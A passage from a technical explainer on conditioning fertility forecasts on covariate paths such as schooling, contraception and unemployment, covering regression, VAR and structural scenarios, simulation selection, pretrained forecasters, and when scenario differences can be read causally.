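Even a strict test would not prove that one thing causes another. Sales of pregnancy tests help to forecast births, but handing out free tests would not increase births. *Double Machine Learning Based Structure Identification from Temporal Data* (2023) notes that Granger causality does not imply true causality in general, and gives conditions under which it does. Earlier proofs of this kind assumed that the data include every relevant variable. National fertility data don't. For instance, they omit ideas about family size, which may change both schooling and births. The five-year interval between observations is another problem, because couples can make decisions about having children within a month. According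 to *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes* (2016), infrequent sampling can distort Granger causality and sometimes create it where there is none.

### Choosing between similar measures

There are several ways to measure schooling and access to contraception. Liu and Raftery chose between them with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra coefficients:

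BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here k is the number of coefficients, n the number of observations and L the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. The preferred model has the lowest BIC. With 666 observations, each extra coefficient adds about 6.5 to the BIC, so it has to raise ln(L) by more than 3.25 to lower the BIC overall.

Schooling could lower fertility in two ways. Women who have been to school may earn more and so give up more income when they have a child, in which case women's attainment would be the right measure. Or children in school may cost their parents more and work less, in which case it would be children's enrolment. When Liu and Raftery included both, only the share of women with at least lower secondary schooling was significant, with a coefficient of 2.11. The coefficients for primary and secondary enrolment were both −0.16, the wrong sign.

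Poor data may explain part of enrolment's failure. Liu and Raftery used net enrolment, which requires pupils' ages as well as their number, and many countries lack this information for many years. They filled some gaps by interpolation and by estimating net enrolment from the simpler gross enrolment ratio, but still had only 550 observations. Errors in the filled-in values would tend to pull the coefficients towards zero.

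They also found that, relative to women with no schooling, a ten-percentage-point rise in the share whose highest level was lower secondary went with an extra fall in the TFR of about 0.27. The extra fall was 0.03 for completed primary school and 0.16 for upper secondary. There is strong evidence that lower secondary schooling matters more than primary, but only weak evidence that it matters more than upper secondary.

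The candidate covariates for family planning were contraceptive use and unmet need, which is the share of married or cohabiting women who want to delay or stop having children but use no contraception. With both in the regression, the coefficient for modern contraceptive use was 2.74, while the coefficient for the change in unmet need was 0.15 and not significant. Unmet need is an ambiguous guide to fertility because it can fall either when women start using contraception, which lowers fertility, or when they decide they want more children. It can also rise early in a fertility transition if women start wanting fewer children before family planning services become available.

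Contraceptive use also has drawbacks as a covariate. The data don't account for differences in how well modern methods work, and the long series covers only women who are married or living with a partner. Figures for all women begin only in 1990, so using them reduces the sample to 344 observations. Liu also ran the regression on this smaller sample and again found a large coefficient for contraceptive use, though it was smaller in sub-Saharan Africa than elsewhere.

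Schooling and contraceptive use went with smaller falls in the TFR in sub-Saharan Africa than elsewhere, which matters for Nigeria. Outside the region, an extra ten points of schooling went with an extra fall of 0.18, and ten points of contraceptive use with 0.34. Within the region, the figures were 0.12 and 0.18. Liu and Raftery, in *Accelerating fertility decline through education and family planning*, mention larger desired families and weaker schools as possible reasons. However, only the difference for contraception is statistically significant, and BIC favours the model with no regional differences in the coefficients.

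### Reference paths and target paths

Forecasters can project each covariate as a point path, with a single value for each period, or as a distribution of many possible paths. A point path suits the question of what would happen if the covariate followed exactly that path. A reference scenario needs a distribution, because nobody knows, for example, how fast schooling will spread without a new policy. Official forecasters often use single values for fertility itself. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, cites a survey of European statistical offices in which fertility forecasts tended to rely on expert panels and have no probabilities attached.

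Liu takes distributions for schooling, contraceptive use and GDP per capita from three separate models, and draws one path from each for every simulated fertility path. The schooling projections follow a method from the Wittgenstein Centre, a demographic research centre in Vienna. To work out the usual rise in schooling, Liu uses a simple version of it:

z(next share) = z(current share) + μ + b

The probit function z converts a share into the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left. The average step for all countries is μ, and b is the country's deviation from it. Equal steps in z make the share rise slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again near 100%. With a made-up step of 0.15, a country's share would rise in five years from 10% to about 13%, from 50% to 56%, or from 90% to 92%. The median rise of 4.5 points would therefore be a poor guide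 for a country where almost all women have been to secondary school.

A target path is worked out backwards from a goal. For universal lower secondary schooling by 2030, Liu's method treats the target as if it were a future observation and lets attainment rise as fast as necessary to meet it. The path has to account for the ages of the people it counts. A girl who finishes lower secondary school at 15 in 2030 does not join the 20–39 age group until 2035. Unless adults return to school, some women who missed out will remain in that group until the mid-2050s.

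How a target is defined can matter as much as its date. Suppose that 15% of women use modern contraception, 5% use traditional methods and 20% have an unmet need, for a total demand of 40%. If "universal access" means that all women with an unmet need adopt modern methods, modern use has to reach 35%. If it means that modern methods satisfy 75% of demand, modern use has to reach only 30%. Liu uses both definitions.

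Target paths often lie outside past experience. A country that goes from 50% to 100% in ten years must gain 25 percentage points every five years, more than five times the median rise. Liu acknowledges that the acceleration in the target scenarios has no historical precedent, and that the past relationship between schooling and fertility may not hold at such speeds. The path after the target year also needs an assumption, and Liu assumes that governments keep up the effort until 2100.

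### Do the paths fit together?

Covariate paths that look reasonable separately can be implausible together, such as rapid gains in schooling with stagnant income. Götmark and Andersson found that schooling and income go together across countries, but in Liu's data the correlation between gains in schooling and economic growth over five-year periods is only 0.05. It is therefore not unusual for schooling to rise quickly in a weak economy for a few years. Liu's target scenarios, which speed up schooling but leave GDP on its reference path, are easy to defend over that period but harder to defend over several decades, because governments have to pay teachers and educated workers tend to earn more.

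Schooling and contraception are more closely linked. In Liu and Raftery's regressions with the expected fall, the schooling coefficient is 2.03 just before contraception enters and 1.52 afterwards. The drop of 0.51 is about 0.19 times the contraception coefficient of 2.67, which implies that ten extra points of schooling usually came with about 1.9 extra points of contraceptive use. Liu's target scenarios similarly assume that for every ten extra points of schooling, about 2.8% of women move from having no demand for family planning to using modern contraception. That figure comes from a simple regression across countries and periods, so it may partly reflect other differences between them.

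A scenario that expands schooling faster but leaves contraceptive use on its reference path will therefore understate the likely fall in fertility. One solution is to raise both paths together. Another is to leave contraception out of the model and use the larger schooling coefficient that results, as Liu does for the scenario in which only the schooling goal is met. Using the larger coefficient and also raising contraceptive use would count part of the fall twice.

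### How covariate uncertainty widens the forecast

If the covariate's path is uncertain, the fertility forecast becomes less certain too. For one covariate X with coefficient b,

Var(fertility) = Var(fertility if X is known) + b² × Var(X)

provided that errors in forecasting X are unrelated to the other errors. Suppose that the standard deviation of the fertility forecast would be 0.5 children per woman if the covariates were known. The 95% interval is then 2 × 1.96 × 0.5 = 1.96 wide. Now let the forecast of contraceptive use several decades ahead have a standard deviation of ten percentage points. With a coefficient of 2.67, this adds a standard deviation of 0.267, and the total becomes √(0.5² + 0.267²) = 0.567. The next rows of the table add schooling, also with a standard deviation of ten points and with a coefficient of 1.52.

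| What is uncertain | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Fertility, with known covariates | 1.96 |
| Fertility and contraceptive use | 2.22 |
| Fertility, contraceptive use and schooling, if the two covariates are unrelated | 2.30 |
| The same, if their correlation is 0.5 | 2.43 |

The interval in the last row is wider because both covariates tend to be too high or too low together in that case. A forecaster who draws the two paths independently would report an interval that is too narrow.

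Uncertainty about future covariates widens the fertility interval only slightly over a single five-year period. When Liu projected fertility for 2015–2020, the average 95% interval was 0.803 wide with the actual covariate values and 0.832 with forecasts of them, an increase of 3.5%. BayesTFR, which uses no covariates, gave an interval 0.805 wide. That interval already reflects unexpected changes in schooling and contraception, because they contributed to the past errors used to fit the model. Adding covariate uncertainty to it therefore counts that uncertainty twice. The variance to which covariate uncertainty is added must come from a model that includes the covariates, although in Liu's test even using their actual values made the interval only 0.2% narrower than BayesTFR's.

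## Ways to condition the baseline on a covariate path

To condition a fertility baseline on a future path for unemployment, a forecaster needs a rule for how far to move the fertility forecast. The six main kinds of rule can give different forecasts for the same path, because most estimate the fertility that usually accompanies it, while one estimates what would happen to fertility if a particular cause produced the path.

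### Regression with autoregressive errors

The simplest rule is a regression of the TFR on the covariate, with errors that persist from one year to the next:

TFR(t) = α + β × X(t) + n(t)

n(t) = φ × n(t − 1) + e(t)

Here X is the unemployment rate, n is the part of fertility that unemployment does not explain, and e is a new random error each year. If φ is 0.8 and the TFR is now 0.10 above the regression line, the forecast is 0.08 above the line next year and 0.064 above it the year after. Without the second equation, the forecast would return to the line next year.

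When a planner compares forecasts under two unemployment paths, α and n are the same in both and cancel out, so the forecasts differ by β times the difference between the paths. The autoregressive part makes the forecast more accurate and its interval more realistic, but the estimated effect of unemployment depends only on β.

With a single β, fertility responds to unemployment in the same year. Pregnancy alone takes nine months, so a more realistic model, a transfer function, gives each of the last K years its own weight:

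TFR(t) = α + v₀X(t) + v₁X(t − 1) + … + v_K X(t − K) + n(t)

In the table below, with invented weights, unemployment rises by 3 points for one year and then returns to its old path.

| Years after the rise | Weight per point | Change in TFR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.005 | −0.015 |
| 1 | −0.010 | −0.030 |
| 2 | −0.004 | −0.012 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.024 |

The TFR later recovers most of its early fall, as it would if couples mainly postponed births. The weights add up to −0.005, the long-run change in the TFR for each percentage point of a permanent rise in unemployment. A forecaster who included only the first two lags would estimate a long-run effect three times as large. But unemployment usually changes little from one year to the next, so a regression on one country's data gives very imprecise estimates of the separate weights.

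Both models need a long series for the country, and both fail easily when fertility and the covariate have trends. Almost anything that rose steadily while fertility fell will get a negative coefficient, whether or not it affected births. Using yearly changes removes much of this problem but makes long forecasts very uncertain, because each year's error then stays in the TFR permanently. In Lutz and Goldstein's collection *How to Deal with Uncertainty in Population Forecasting?* (2004), Keilman and Pham describe this difficulty in a Dutch forecast, where time-series models gave a 95% interval of 0.6 to 2.8 for the TFR in 2050. The forecasters then looked at first, second and later births separately and settled on 1.1 to 2.3.

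Individual records can help when the national series is too short. In *Combining individual- and population-level data*, Ellison, Berrington and colleagues (2023) used the birth histories of 18,218 women in England and Wales, split into 357,287 records that each cover one woman for one year. For each number of previous children, they fitted a separate model of the chance of a birth in a given year, based on the woman's age, birth cohort, qualifications, country of birth and time since her last child. They then combined these models with national birth rates to forecast fertility by level of education, which the national data do not record.

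### Forecasting fertility and the covariate together

A regression takes the covariate's path as given, which is a problem if fertility affects the covariate. For example, *Reversing fertility decline in Japan with foreign pro-natalist policies, 1990–2035* considers the share of the population aged 0–14 as a predictor of the TFR, alongside GDP per capita, the marriage rate and family benefits. Past births largely determine that share, so a forecaster can't choose its path independently of fertility.

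A vector autoregression (VAR) forecasts all the variables together, each from the recent past of all of them. If y(t) is the list of variables in year t,

y(t) = c + B₁y(t − 1) + … + B_p y(t − p) + u(t)

where the B matrices hold the coefficients and u(t) contains one forecast error for each variable. Errors in the same year can be correlated, so news about one variable changes the forecast of the others.

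Doan, Litterman and Sims (1984), in *Forecasting and Conditional Projection Using Realistic Prior Distributions*, showed how to make conditional forecasts with a VAR of the American economy. They warned that "no automatic causal interpretations arise from models like ours". Waggoner and Zha (1998), in *Conditional Forecasts in Dynamic Multivariate Models*, added prediction intervals. They write each possible future as the forecast without further shocks plus the effects of the shocks that arrive later. A fixed path for unemployment then restricts the shocks:

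R′ε = r

Here ε lists all future shocks, R holds the response of unemployment to each of them, and r is the gap between the chosen path and the forecast without shocks. Many combinations of shocks can satisfy this equation. Their average is

E(ε) = R(R′R)⁻¹r

which is also the combination with the smallest sum of squares, and therefore the most likely one. The model turns these shocks into a fertility forecast, and the shocks that the condition leaves free provide the interval around it.

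With two variables and one year the calculation is short. Suppose, with invented numbers, that errors in forecasting the TFR have a standard deviation of 0.05, that errors in forecasting unemployment have one of 1.5 percentage points, and that the correlation between them is −0.4. The scenario sets unemployment 3 points above its forecast. Then

change in TFR forecast = −0.4 × (0.05 / 1.5) × 3 = −0.04

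new standard deviation = 0.05 × √(1 − 0.4²) ≈ 0.046

If the original forecast was 1.60 with an 80% interval of 1.54 to 1.66, the new one is 1.56 with an interval of 1.50 to 1.62. Even knowing unemployment perfectly narrows the interval by only 8%.

The calculation describes an association, so it also works in reverse. If the TFR turns out 0.05 above its forecast, the unemployment forecast should fall by 0.4 × (1.5 / 0.05) × 0.05, or 0.6 points. This does not imply that a government could cut unemployment by 0.6 points by encouraging births. The conditional forecast is the same whether the correlation of −0.4 arises because job losses discourage births, because pessimism leads firms to stop hiring and couples to postpone children, or for both reasons.

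A VAR also needs a lot of data. With m variables and p lags it has m²p + m coefficients, so four variables and two lags require estimating 36 coefficients from perhaps fifty years of national data. Waggoner and Zha's example has six monthly American series and thirteen lags, and so 474 coefficients. They used data up to the end of 1980 and forecast the next four years, given the actual path of the central bank's interest rate. With the coefficients fixed at their best estimates, the forecasts of inflation and unemployment were far off in every year. Allowing for uncertainty in the coefficients moved the central forecasts, and most outcomes fell within or close to the 68% intervals.

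The chosen path is itself evidence about the coefficients, so any allowance for their uncertainty has to take it into account. Waggoner and Zha draw a future that meets the condition, re-estimate the coefficients as if that future had happened, and repeat the two steps many times. Annual fertility series are much shorter than their monthly series, so a forecaster who doesn't re-estimate the coefficients may get an interval that is much too narrow and centered on the wrong value.

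### Which shocks may produce the path

Unemployment can rise for several reasons. An ordinary conditional forecast uses the most likely mixture of them, but a planner often has one in mind. *Structural Scenario Analysis with SVARs* (Antolin-Diaz, Petrella and Rubio-Ramírez, 2018) shows how much this can matter by forecasting American output and inflation on the assumption that the central bank lowers its interest rate to 1% and keeps it there for two years. In the ordinary conditional forecast, both are lower than they would otherwise be, because the bank usually cuts rates when the economy is weak. If only monetary policy shocks may lower the rate, both are higher.

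The same thing can happen in the fertility example. Suppose two independent shocks affect unemployment and fertility. The first is an economic downturn. A downturn of one standard deviation raises unemployment by 1.2 points and lowers the TFR by 0.0435. The second is a more generous unemployment benefit, which leads more people to register as unemployed but also makes couples' incomes more secure. A one-standard-deviation increase in generosity raises unemployment by 0.9 points and the TFR by 0.0247. These invented effects reproduce the standard deviations and the correlation of −0.4 used above.

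| What may raise unemployment by 3 points | Shocks needed, in standard deviations | Change in TFR |
|---|---|---|
| Either cause | Downturn 1.6, benefit 1.2 | −0.04 |
| Downturn only | Downturn 2.5 | −0.11 |
| Benefit only | Benefit 3.3 | +0.08 |

Waggoner and Zha proved that the forecast in the first row does not depend on how the forecaster divides the errors into shocks. The other two rows do, because many other pairs of causes would fit the same data equally well and give different numbers. The forecaster therefore needs outside assumptions to tell the causes apart, and whether those assumptions are credible is a question of identification.

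Antolin-Diaz and colleagues also leave the other shocks free to vary as usual. In the second row, for instance, changes in benefits could still raise or lower the TFR, although their expected effect is zero. Earlier studies tended to fix the other shocks at zero, which makes the interval too narrow.

An extreme scenario may also be a poor guide because people could respond to it in ways they never have before. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues measure how far a scenario shifts the shocks from their usual distribution, and express the result as the bias of a coin. A value of 0.501, a nearly fair coin, means the scenario is ordinary, while 0.99 means it is very unusual. The benefit-only row in the example would be suspect for this reason, because if benefit shocks are normally distributed, one of 3.3 standard deviations or more should happen less than once in two thousand years.

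The R package *APRScenario*, available on CRAN, can run these scenarios, but versions before 0.0.4.0 gave wrong results three or more periods ahead. Scenarios run with those versions need to be rerun.

### Adding deviations to the baseline

A VAR for a single country is little help with schooling, which changes slowly and usually in one direction. For slow covariates it makes more sense to keep a baseline estimated from many countries and add a term for the covariate's departure from its expected path:

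TFR(t + 1) = TFR(t) − g(TFR(t)) − b × [ΔX(t) − expected ΔX(t)] + ε(t)

Here g is the baseline's expected fall and ΔX is the rise in schooling over the period. The term with b is the correction introduced earlier to avoid counting the usual rise in schooling twice. Liu's projections for Nigeria use a version of this approach.

The method requires comparable data from many countries and a forecast of the covariate for the reference scenario. Any error in that forecast carries over into the difference between scenarios.

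The baseline also determines how the effect changes over time. Take the made-up country whose double logistic curve appeared earlier, and suppose that extra schooling has just lowered its TFR by 0.10, with no further departure from the expected path. If this happens early in the transition, when the TFR is 5.9 instead of 6.0, the country sooner reaches the stage where fertility falls fastest, and five years later the gap has grown to 0.19. Later in the transition, at a TFR of 3.2 instead of 3.3, the decline is already slowing, and the gap shrinks to 0.07 over the same period. The lasting effect of a schooling programme therefore depends on when it starts, even though b is the same.

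In Phase III the effect fades. In the version of BayesTFR with ρ = 0.89, a family benefit that raises the TFR once by 0.10 leaves a difference of 0.056 after 25 years, because 0.89⁵ is about 0.56. That rate of fading comes from past swings in fertility with many different causes. A benefit that families continue to receive might have a more durable effect, and a one-off bonus that only brings births forward might have a shorter one. The forecaster has to decide whether the new policy changes the long-run mean or only the current TFR. By default, the equation changes only the current TFR.

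### Keeping the futures that meet the condition

A forecaster who already has thousands of simulated futures can select those in which the covariate follows the scenario's path. Sanderson, Scherbov, O'Neill and Lutz did this with 2,000 simulations of the world's population, in the collection edited by Lutz and Goldstein. They divided the futures into thirds by average TFR between 2000 and 2050, and again into thirds by average life expectancy. Among futures with medium life expectancy, the median population in 2050 was 7.7 billion if fertility was low and 10.0 billion if it was high. The 80% intervals, 7.0 to 8.3 billion and 9.2 to 10.9 billion, do not overlap.

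They selected simulated futures by their fertility and looked at the consequences for population. To condition fertility on unemployment or schooling, a forecaster needs simulations that each contain a path for the covariate as well as one for the TFR, with realistic correlations between the two. If the forecaster drew the paths independently, futures selected by the covariate would have the same distribution of fertility as the rest, apart from chance.

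Sanderson and colleagues also ask how much a forecast might change after ten more years of data. They split their simulations by whether world population in 2010 was above or below its median. The median for 2100, originally 8.4 billion, became 9.3 billion in the upper half and 7.7 billion in the lower half. A planner could split fertility simulations by schooling in the same way, to see how much the next decade of schooling data might change the forecast.

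Selection is easy to explain and works with almost any simulation model, however complicated. Waggoner and Zha also use it for conditions that allow a range of values instead of an exact path. But few simulations may meet the condition. In the unemployment example, only 3.8% of simulations, about 76 out of 2,000, have unemployment between 2.5 and 3.5 points above forecast. The lower end of an 80% interval for the TFR then depends on the seven or eight simulations with the lowest TFRs. There may be no simulations left if a condition has to hold for several years, or if it requires universal schooling by 2030 in a country that is nowhere near it. The forecaster can widen the range, but most of the selected simulations will then lie near the edge closest to the original forecast, so the scenario will be milder than described.

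We can also use selection to find how strongly a covariate must be correlated with the outcome for a given scenario to be credible. Sanderson and colleagues describe an earlier calculation by Alho, who treated the UN's world population forecast for 2025 as conditional on successful family planning programmes. The UN's high and low variants would contain the outcome with 75% probability only if knowing that the programmes would succeed removed at least 42% of the variance in an existing forecast. Alho thought this reduction was far too large. In a simple two-variable model, the share of variance removed is the square of the correlation, so removing 42% requires a correlation of about 0.65, while the correlation of −0.4 in the unemployment example removes 16%.

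### Neural and pretrained models

A neural network can take covariates as additional inputs. In a network like NeuralTFR, the natural design is to supply schooling for each past year to the layer that processes the history, and the scenario's schooling for each future year to the layer that makes the forecast. The network then estimates

P(future TFR | past TFR, past X, future X)

without a fixed equation for how X and the TFR are related. The NeuralTFR of Ciganda and colleagues has no such inputs, so anyone who wanted to use it this way would have to add them and train it again.

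A newer option is a forecasting model pretrained on a large collection of time series, which needs no further training. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes one that accepts covariates. The user supplies the history of every series and the future values of any covariate whose path is known, and a marker identifies the missing future values. Some of the model's layers combine information over time within each series, and others combine information across related series at the same point in time. This lets the model estimate the link between covariate and outcome from the history it receives. In a test with shop sales, it forecast higher sales when the user assumed more promotions. For a promotion that never stopped, which had no precedent in the data, it forecast high sales with a much wider interval.

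Known future covariates can improve accuracy. *t0 (2026)*, which describes a similar model, reports that supplying them reduced errors by a further 6.3 percentage points relative to a simple benchmark, on test problems that had such covariates. Other pretrained models accept only one series. *Time series Foundation Models based on Physics-Informed Synthetic Histories (2026)*, a study of solar power forecasts, describes the usual workaround of adding a separate linear regression on the covariates. This is close to the regression at the start of this section, with a pretrained model in place of the autoregressive errors.

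*WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such models handle scenarios. It used series from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks, and imposed known covariate effects so that the right answer to each scenario was known. Some scenarios repeated covariate values from the history, while others went beyond them. The scores below give the reduction in error relative to a forecast that repeats the last value.

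| Model | Covariate values seen before | Values outside the past range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (language model) | 84.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (language model) | 84.3% | 42.6% |
| TS-ICL (pretrained forecaster) | 80.4% | 23.6% |
| XGBoost (regression with decision trees) | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Linear regression | 49.0% | −6.7% |

Every model did much worse outside the past range. Results there were worse still when several covariates changed at once, with Claude Opus 4.8 scoring 75% for one covariate and 19% for five. More past examples of covariate changes improved the results. Linear regression's poor result is weak evidence against the regressions described earlier, because Ashok and colleagues used a version with no lags and no autoregressive errors.

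These results are not encouraging for long-run fertility scenarios. The shortest histories in the test had about 1,000 time steps, whereas an annual TFR series that starts in 1950 has fewer than 80. In many countries schooling has risen almost without interruption, so a model has no repeated rises and falls from which to estimate the effect of schooling. A target such as universal schooling also usually lies outside the country's past range. Giving the model data from many countries together might help, since some have already reached schooling levels that others are still aiming for.

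No published study appears to test a pretrained model with future covariates on national TFRs. The nearest work covers other outcomes. *Comparative Analysis of Time Series Foundation Models for Demographic Forecasting (2025)* covers the US population, and *Zero-Shot Forecasting Mortality Rates (2025)* covers death rates. *Forecasting Commencing Enrolments Under Data Sparsity (2026)* uses annual series of university enrolments that are about as short as fertility series. Its method allows for future covariate paths, but the reported forecasts use only past values.

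Researchers have used neural networks with covariates to predict births. *BRP-Net* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses economic, educational and population data to predict birth rates in Chinese cities. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) describes a network trained on about 19 million life histories to predict which individuals would have a child. The network scored no better than a simpler model built from decision trees. Neither study shows how a country's TFR would change under an alternative path for schooling or income.

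Even an accurate network trained on historical fertility data would estimate an association, which may not be causal. Ashok and colleagues set the covariates in their simulators themselves, so the link between covariate and outcome was causal. With historical data, the network's estimate for schooling would include the effects of whatever else usually changed along with it.

### Which method for which question

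| Question | Method | What it needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do births in one country usually move in the years after a rise in unemployment? | Regression with autoregressive errors, or a transfer function | A long series for that country | Common trends look like an effect |
| What fertility is likely if unemployment follows this path, whatever the reason? | VAR conditioned on the path | Long series for a few variables | Too many coefficients for the data |
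| What fertility is likely if a downturn alone produces the path? | VAR with restrictions on the shocks | The same, plus assumptions that separate the causes | Wrong assumptions can reverse the sign |
| How would fertility change over decades if schooling spread faster than expected? | Deviations added to the baseline | Data from many countries and an expected path for schooling | Double counting, or an effect that lasts too long or fades too soon |
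| What do the futures with high contraceptive use have in common? | Selection among simulated futures | Many joint simulations of fertility and covariates | Too few futures meet the condition |
| What is the forecast if several covariates stay within their past range? | Neural or pretrained model | Long histories, or many countries, with varied covariates | Large errors outside the past range |

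## When a scenario difference can be read as a causal effect

Liu's model puts Nigeria's TFR 0.18 lower in 2030–2035 if every girl finishes lower secondary school. An education minister will probably take this to mean that getting every girl through school would lower the TFR by 0.18. That is correct only if schooling itself produces the difference, and not something that usually accompanies it. Write x₀ for the reference path of schooling and x₁ for the faster one. A conditional forecast gives

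observed difference = E(F | H, X = x₀) − E(F | H, X = x₁)

while the minister needs

causal difference = E(F | H, do(X = x₀)) − E(F | H, do(X = x₁))

where E is the expected value and F, H and X are again future fertility, past fertility and schooling. The two differences are equal if observing a path and bringing it about have the same consequences for fertility. Pearl (2010), in *Exogeneity Revisited*, writes this condition as P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x), and argues that data on x and y cannot establish it by themselves. The same correlation could arise because schooling lowers fertility or because a third factor changes both. The forecaster has to add assumptions about what affects what.

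### A diagram with four variables

A causal diagram is a compact way to write such assumptions down. Each arrow means that one variable directly affects another. Take household wealth (W), women's schooling (S), contraceptive use (C) and fertility (F), with these arrows:

- W → S, because richer families can pay school fees.
- W → F, because richer families rely less on their children's work.
- S → C and C → F, because women who have been to school use more contraception, which prevents births.
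- S → F, because schooling also affects births in other ways, for example through better jobs.

The missing arrows are assumptions too. This diagram has no arrow from F to S, so it rules out the possibility that a pregnancy ends a girl's schooling.

Schooling affects fertility along S → F and S → C → F. The path S ← W → F also connects them, but it begins with an arrow into schooling. Pearl calls this a back-door path. It makes schooled women have fewer children even if their schooling has no effect at all. Under the back-door criterion, a forecaster can recover the causal effect by adjusting for a set of variables that blocks every back-door path and contains nothing that schooling affects. Here wealth is enough:

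E(F | do(S = s)) = Σ E(F | S = s, W = w) × P(W = w)

where the sum runs over levels of wealth. In this made-up population, half the women come from poorer families and half from richer ones.

| Family | Share who finished secondary school | Births per woman, finished | Births per woman, did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer | 20% | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Richer | 70% | 3.4 | 4.0 |

Finishing school lowers fertility by 0.6 births in both groups. But most of the women who finished are from richer families, so a simple comparison gives 3.73 births for women who finished and 5.09 for those who didn't, a gap of 1.36. The formula weights both columns by the wealth distribution of the whole population and gives 4.15 and 4.75, which recovers the correct gap of 0.6.

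### Common causes

Forecasters rarely have data on every common cause, and changing ideas about family size are especially hard to measure. A fall in fertility among women whom the covariate could not have affected suggests that a common cause has been missed. For example, if births to women in their forties drop as fast as births to women in their twenties just after a school expansion, something other than the new schools is probably responsible, since the older women had left school long before.

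Comparing changes within countries removes any common cause that stays constant, such as a country's geography. For causes that change and that nobody has measured, the best available remedy is often to work out how much damage they could do. In a linear model,

bias = γ × δ

where γ is the effect of the omitted factor on fertility and δ is how much that factor usually changes with one unit of schooling. Suppose that ten extra points of schooling usually come with a fall of 0.1 in the number of children women want, for reasons unrelated to schooling. If each child fewer wanted lowers the TFR by 0.8, the bias is 0.08. Liu and Raftery's coefficient implies a fall of 0.15 for ten points of schooling, so a fairly modest change in ideas could account for half of it.

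### Births that change the covariate

Fertility can also affect the covariate. Duflo, Dupas and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Impacts of Secondary Education*, followed young women in Ghana who had qualified for senior high school but could not pay the fees. Of those without a scholarship, 18% had already been pregnant by 2009, when they were about 18. Some girls who become pregnant leave school because of the baby, and a regression of births on years of schooling would make these cases look like evidence that schooling prevents births.

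The same problem affects income. Imagine countries where income has no effect on fertility, but each extra birth per woman lowers the logarithm of income per head by 0.4. Let the TFR have a standard deviation of 1 across these countries, and let everything else that affects log income have one of 0.5. A regression of the TFR on log income then has a slope of

−0.4 × 1² / (0.5² + 0.4² × 1²) = −0.98

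A forecaster would conclude that doubling income lowers the TFR by about 0.7, when it would do nothing.

Timing can reveal reverse causation. If past fertility helps to predict income but past income doesn't help to predict fertility, the effect probably runs from births to income. Using earlier values of the covariate reduces this problem but doesn't always remove it, since a woman who plans to have children early may leave school before her first pregnancy. It is safer to use a measure that her own births could not have changed, such as whether there was a free school nearby when she was twelve.

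### Trends that match by accident

In 1974 Clive Granger and Paul Newbold simulated pairs of independent random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. With 50 observations per series, the usual significance test indicated a relationship in about three-quarters of cases, rather than the expected 5%. Economists call this spurious regression. The test assumes that each observation adds independent evidence, but two series that wander or trend can move together for decades by chance.

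Almost any long fertility series is at risk, and a close fit does not remove the risk if the model's errors stay above zero for ten years and then below zero for the next ten.

Working with changes is the simplest remedy, but it discards any real long-run relationship between the levels. Two wandering series have such a relationship, called cointegration, if some combination of them keeps returning to a stable value. A model that allows for it is

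ΔTFR(t) = b × ΔX(t) − λ × [TFR(t − 1) − α − β × X(t − 1)] + e(t)

The term in square brackets is last year's gap between the TFR and its long-run relationship with X, and λ is the share of the gap that closes each year. If λ is 0.2 and the TFR was 0.10 too high last year, the gap alone should lower it by 0.02 this year. If λ is zero, the gap has no effect on the TFR in this equation.

With fewer than 80 annual values, it is hard to tell whether variables return slowly to their long-run relationship or don't return at all. Cointegration also doesn't show which variable causes the other, or whether a third causes both. Ericsson, Hendry and Mizon (1998), in *Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis*, therefore treat causality and exogeneity as separate questions even for cointegrated variables.

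### Counting the usual effect twice

Even with the right causal coefficient, a forecaster can make an error by adding the effect of the whole rise in schooling to the baseline. The baseline already includes the effect of the usual rise, so this counts that part twice. With Liu and Raftery's coefficient, the double counting makes the forecast about 0.07 births per woman too low after five years. Over thirty years the error could reach 0.4, even if schooling follows its usual path.

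This error is easy to miss in the scenario difference. If schooling rises by its usual 4.5 points in one scenario and by 10 in the other, the difference after five years is 0.08 whether or not the forecaster has subtracted the usual rise, because the mistake is the same in both. It no longer cancels in later periods, because the pace of decline in BayesTFR depends on the current TFR, so two forecasts that are both too low will also have the wrong gap between them. The forecaster can check for the error by running the model with the covariate on its expected path, which should reproduce the baseline.

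### Holding contraception fixed

In the four-variable diagram, contraception is a mediator, a variable through which schooling has part of its effect. Suppose finishing school raises contraceptive use by 20 percentage points, which prevents 0.4 births per woman, and schooling prevents another 0.2 in other ways. Adjusting for wealth gives the total effect of 0.6. Adjusting for contraception as well leaves only the direct effect of 0.2, which is the effect a government would see if it built schools and kept contraceptive use unchanged.

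In Liu and Raftery's regression, the schooling coefficient shrinks when contraception is added. This could happen because schooling affects fertility partly through contraception, or because contraception is a common cause of schooling and fertility. In the second case, the smaller coefficient is the better one. The shrinkage alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, so the choice of coefficient depends on whether schooling affects contraception or the reverse. Liu cites evidence that schooling spreads knowledge of family planning and makes it more acceptable, which supports an effect of schooling on contraception. Liu also cites a study in which differences in contraceptive use between education groups were smaller where more women used contraception overall, so the indirect effect of schooling may fade as contraception spreads.

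Even the estimated direct effect of schooling can be wrong. Among women who use contraception, those who never went to school may be unusually determined to have few children, since they started using it without the help that schooling gives. The difference in fertility between users with and without schooling would then partly reflect how many children they want. This could happen even if schooling and wanted family size were unrelated in the population as a whole.

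Selecting people by something that happened after a lottery can make a fair comparison unfair. In Ghana, a lottery decided who got the scholarships, so winners and losers had similar backgrounds. But among the men who had become fathers by 2023, winners were 9.7 percentage points more likely to have grown up in a household with no male head. Duflo and colleagues suspect that the winners who had children early came from poorer families than the other fathers. A forecaster who studied only fathers could mistake the consequences of this difference in background for an effect of schooling.

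### When the relationship changes at low fertility

A causal effect that exists where women average five births may not exist where they average two. In Western Europe and similar countries, for example, Götmark and Andersson found higher fertility where women had more schooling. One possible reason is that women with good jobs can pay for childcare where it is sold, so their income makes children more affordable.

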